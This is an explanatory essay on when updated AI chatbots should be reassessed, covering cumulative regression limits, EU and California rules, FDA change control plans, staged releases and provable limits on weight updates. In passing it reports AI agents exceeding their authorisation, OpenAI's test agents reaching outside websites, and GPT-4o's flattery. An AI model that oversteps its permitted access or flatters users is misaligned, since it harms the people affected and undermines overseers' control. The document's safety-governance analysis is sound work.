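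The old six-month rule addressed a weakness in checking updates one at a time. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when a single update raises its rate of misleading answers by more than two percentage points. Five updates that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate by 7.5 points without triggering a reassessment. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would trigger a reassessment at the second update, when the total rise reached three points.

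The main objection to assessing every version is that it takes too long. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, on the 7th and the 29th. An assessment by outside experts could easily take longer than the 22 days between them, and users would meanwhile be left with faults the developer had already fixed.

Supporters can reply that most updates need only a shorter assessment. The Code of Practice allows lighter, automated evaluations at chosen points between full assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which documents the update of 7 October, lists tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, mental health, hallucination, respect for restrictions and deception, so a developer can evidently repeat a wide range of tests for an incremental update. It is harder to know when a shorter assessment is not enough.

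Changes outside the weights complicate this further. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day has different opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that answers when asked, even if their weights are identical. Both the Code and OpenAI's framework cover changes in how a model is used, but the Commission's test of computing power would not cover this one.

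### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI ordinarily needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application.

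The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria set in advance, and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another.

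Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version misses no more bleeds than the old one on a fixed test. Retraining the program to detect tumours would fall outside the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the law requires permission for significant changes outside an authorised plan.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them and their effects on performance in its original assessment.

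For a chatbot, the greatest advantage would be that the developer had to set limits before seeing the results. A hypothetical plan might let a company train its model to be more persistent, as long as the rate at which the model exceeds its authorisation rises by no more than two percentage points. The company couldn't later decide that a larger rise was worthwhile because the new version completed more tasks.

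Such a plan also changes what a small test can prove. A company that merely looks for a regression may pass an update because its test was too small to find one. If the company must instead show that any rise is below two points, too little evidence counts against the release. Suppose the versions are equally good but give different results on 10% of shared prompts. With a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the thresholds correspond to 1.64 and 0.84 standard errors, so the test needs about:

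n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540 prompts

A test with only 200 prompts would usually fail to show that an equally good version was within the limit. The company would then have to collect more evidence or delay the release.

The main objection is that a general-purpose chatbot has no narrow intended use. The maker of a brain-scan program can list its inputs and the errors that matter, but nobody can do this for every conversation with a chatbot. The developer also can't reliably predict what retraining will do, since the same training data can greatly weaken one model's refusals and barely affect another's.

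A plan could instead specify permitted results, regardless of training method. This would work for faults the developer already measures, such as exceeding authorisation, but would give false confidence about the rest. For example, a plan for GPT-4o based on the tests OpenAI used to approve releases in early 2025 would have set no limit on flattery. The FDA's approach is therefore better suited to a chatbot with a narrow job or a component such as an image filter than to a general assistant.

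### Releasing to a few people first

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", releasing models in stages and learning from their use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it cites its experience with the long-running internal model, whose faults appeared only in limited use, as further support for this approach. It wrote new tests, began monitoring each task from start to finish, and gave users more control.

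OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. In a post before the launch, it said that a group of testers would get them first and that wider access for defensive work would follow.

To see where the benefit of a staged release comes from, suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, an update causes harm in one of every 10,000, and the developer notices after 20 cases. The developer then needs a day to investigate and restore the old version.

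| | Full release | Release to 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Time to reach 20 cases | 29 minutes | 2 days |
| Further cases during the one-day response | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,020 | 30 |

Both releases harm 20 people before the developer notices the problem. The staged release harms fewer people while the developer responds, which usually takes longer than an automatic alarm. According to Mint, in the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

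Critics object that this method relies on exposing people to the hazard. It also works badly when harm is slow to appear. A one-week trial is unlikely to show that a companionable chatbot makes some people dependent over several months, and by then returning to the old version may itself cause distress, as happened with GPT-4o.

Rolling back a model also can't undo some harms, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into another organisation's computers. During testing, OpenAI's agents reached US government websites, an Australian health statistics portal and Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Testing and internal use are therefore an early stage of deployment, and a model withheld from the public can still do harm.

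The usual argument for trying an update with a few users first is that laboratory tests can't reproduce the variety of real use, so some faults would otherwise be found only after everyone has the update. This is persuasive for common, reversible faults. If an agent may exceed its authorisation, the developer can also restrict what it can reach during the trial. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning, which could reveal a regression before the update reaches any user.

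Pre-release tests seem useful even when they don't reproduce real use. In OpenAI's comparison of safety tests with real coding work, models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use, although the rates differed between the two. A company can therefore use tests to reject the worst candidates and staged release to look for problems the tests missed.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

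Neither tests nor trials can check every input. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes a mathematical limit on the update. The method looks for a locally invariant domain, a region of weights around the current ones in which every version of the model provably meets a written requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on a particular task.

Finding the largest such region for a neural network is too difficult, so the method looks for one with a simpler shape. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. An algorithm calculates the worst result any combination of weights in the box could produce, and enlarges the box as far as it can while that result still meets the requirement. A slanted shape called a zonotope can also represent weights that change together.

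A tiny invented model with two weights, 2 and 1, shows how this works. It refuses a request when its score is above zero. For one dangerous request, the score is the first weight minus the second, which gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the model refuses. If each weight can move by up to r, the lowest possible score is:

(2 − r) − (1 + r) = 1 − 2r

With r = 0.4, the lowest score is 0.2, so the model will still refuse this request if the first weight is anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 and the second is anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4.

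Suppose retraining changes the weights to 1.4 and 1.9. The score is −0.5, so the updated model would answer the dangerous request. The method moves each weight to the nearest permitted value, 1.6 and 1.4, which raises the score to 0.2. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm, because it covers every point in the box.

The limit can also block harmless improvements. Weights of 1.8 and 1.7 would give a score of 0.1, so the model would still refuse, but the second weight is outside the box. The method would reduce that weight to 1.4 and might lose some of what the model had just learned.

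The researchers tested the method on academic benchmarks for learning a series of tasks and for fine-tuning foundation models. It performed as well as or better than common methods that discourage forgetting but offer no guarantees. These experiments were far smaller than retraining a commercial chatbot. In a network with many layers, the calculated worst case tends to become much worse than anything that would really happen, so the method leaves little room for useful updates.

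A larger problem for chatbots is writing the requirement precisely. The requirement "Refuse these 1,000 requests" is precise, but a guarantee for those requests doesn't automatically cover new wordings of them. Other requirements, such as "Do not flatter people in a way that harms them", have no agreed mathematical form. A guarantee about the weights also wouldn't prevent a fault in the system prompt or serving software, such as the one that affected Grok in July 2025.

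The method could still be useful for small parts of a system. For instance, a developer might certify that retraining a safety filter will not make it miss a fixed set of known attacks, while testing the chatbot in other ways. This would rule out one kind of regression in future updates, which an ordinary test can't do.

### A warmer chatbot under each rule

A company might train its chatbot on 10,000 new conversations to make it warmer and more encouraging, while adding no new tools or uses and leaving the model's scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity unchanged.

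If each conversation contains 1,000 tokens and training goes through the set three times, the model trains on 30 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 200 billion weights would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of that would be 10²⁵, about 280,000 times as many as the update would use.

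| Rule | What triggers it | New assessment for the warmer chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | No, because a general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the duty does not apply yet |
| Commission guidelines | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original computing power | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable systemic risk is materially undermined | Only if the company has evidence of a material change |
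| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No, because this model is below the threshold; for a larger one, it would depend on the company's own definition |
| FDA device rules | A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, outside an authorised plan | No, unless the chatbot is a medical device |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, significantly different deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | No |
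| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | A regular Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | No separate assessment |

If the company sold the chatbot as a treatment for depression, changing its warmth might affect both how well the treatment works and how dependent patients become, so the company would probably need the FDA's permission unless an authorised plan covered the change. The FDA's rules would require nothing for a general chatbot used by the same people for the same purpose.

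The Code of Practice is the rule most likely to cover the general chatbot, because it includes changes in what a model tends to do. But the company would have to connect the warmer manner to a systemic risk, such as harmful manipulation, and have grounds to believe that the risk had changed. If it tested for flattery and found a large rise, it might have to reassess the model before release. Without such a test, it could release the same update and perhaps learn of the problem only through the monitoring that the Code requires after release.

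A company could avoid this by running a short set of behavioural tests on every update, however small, and comparing the results with the last fully assessed version's. For the warmer chatbot, the tests would need to cover flattery, emotional reliance and refusals, because earlier updates and experiments have shown that training on users' approval or on harmless examples can affect all three. None of the rules in the table requires these tests for every update.
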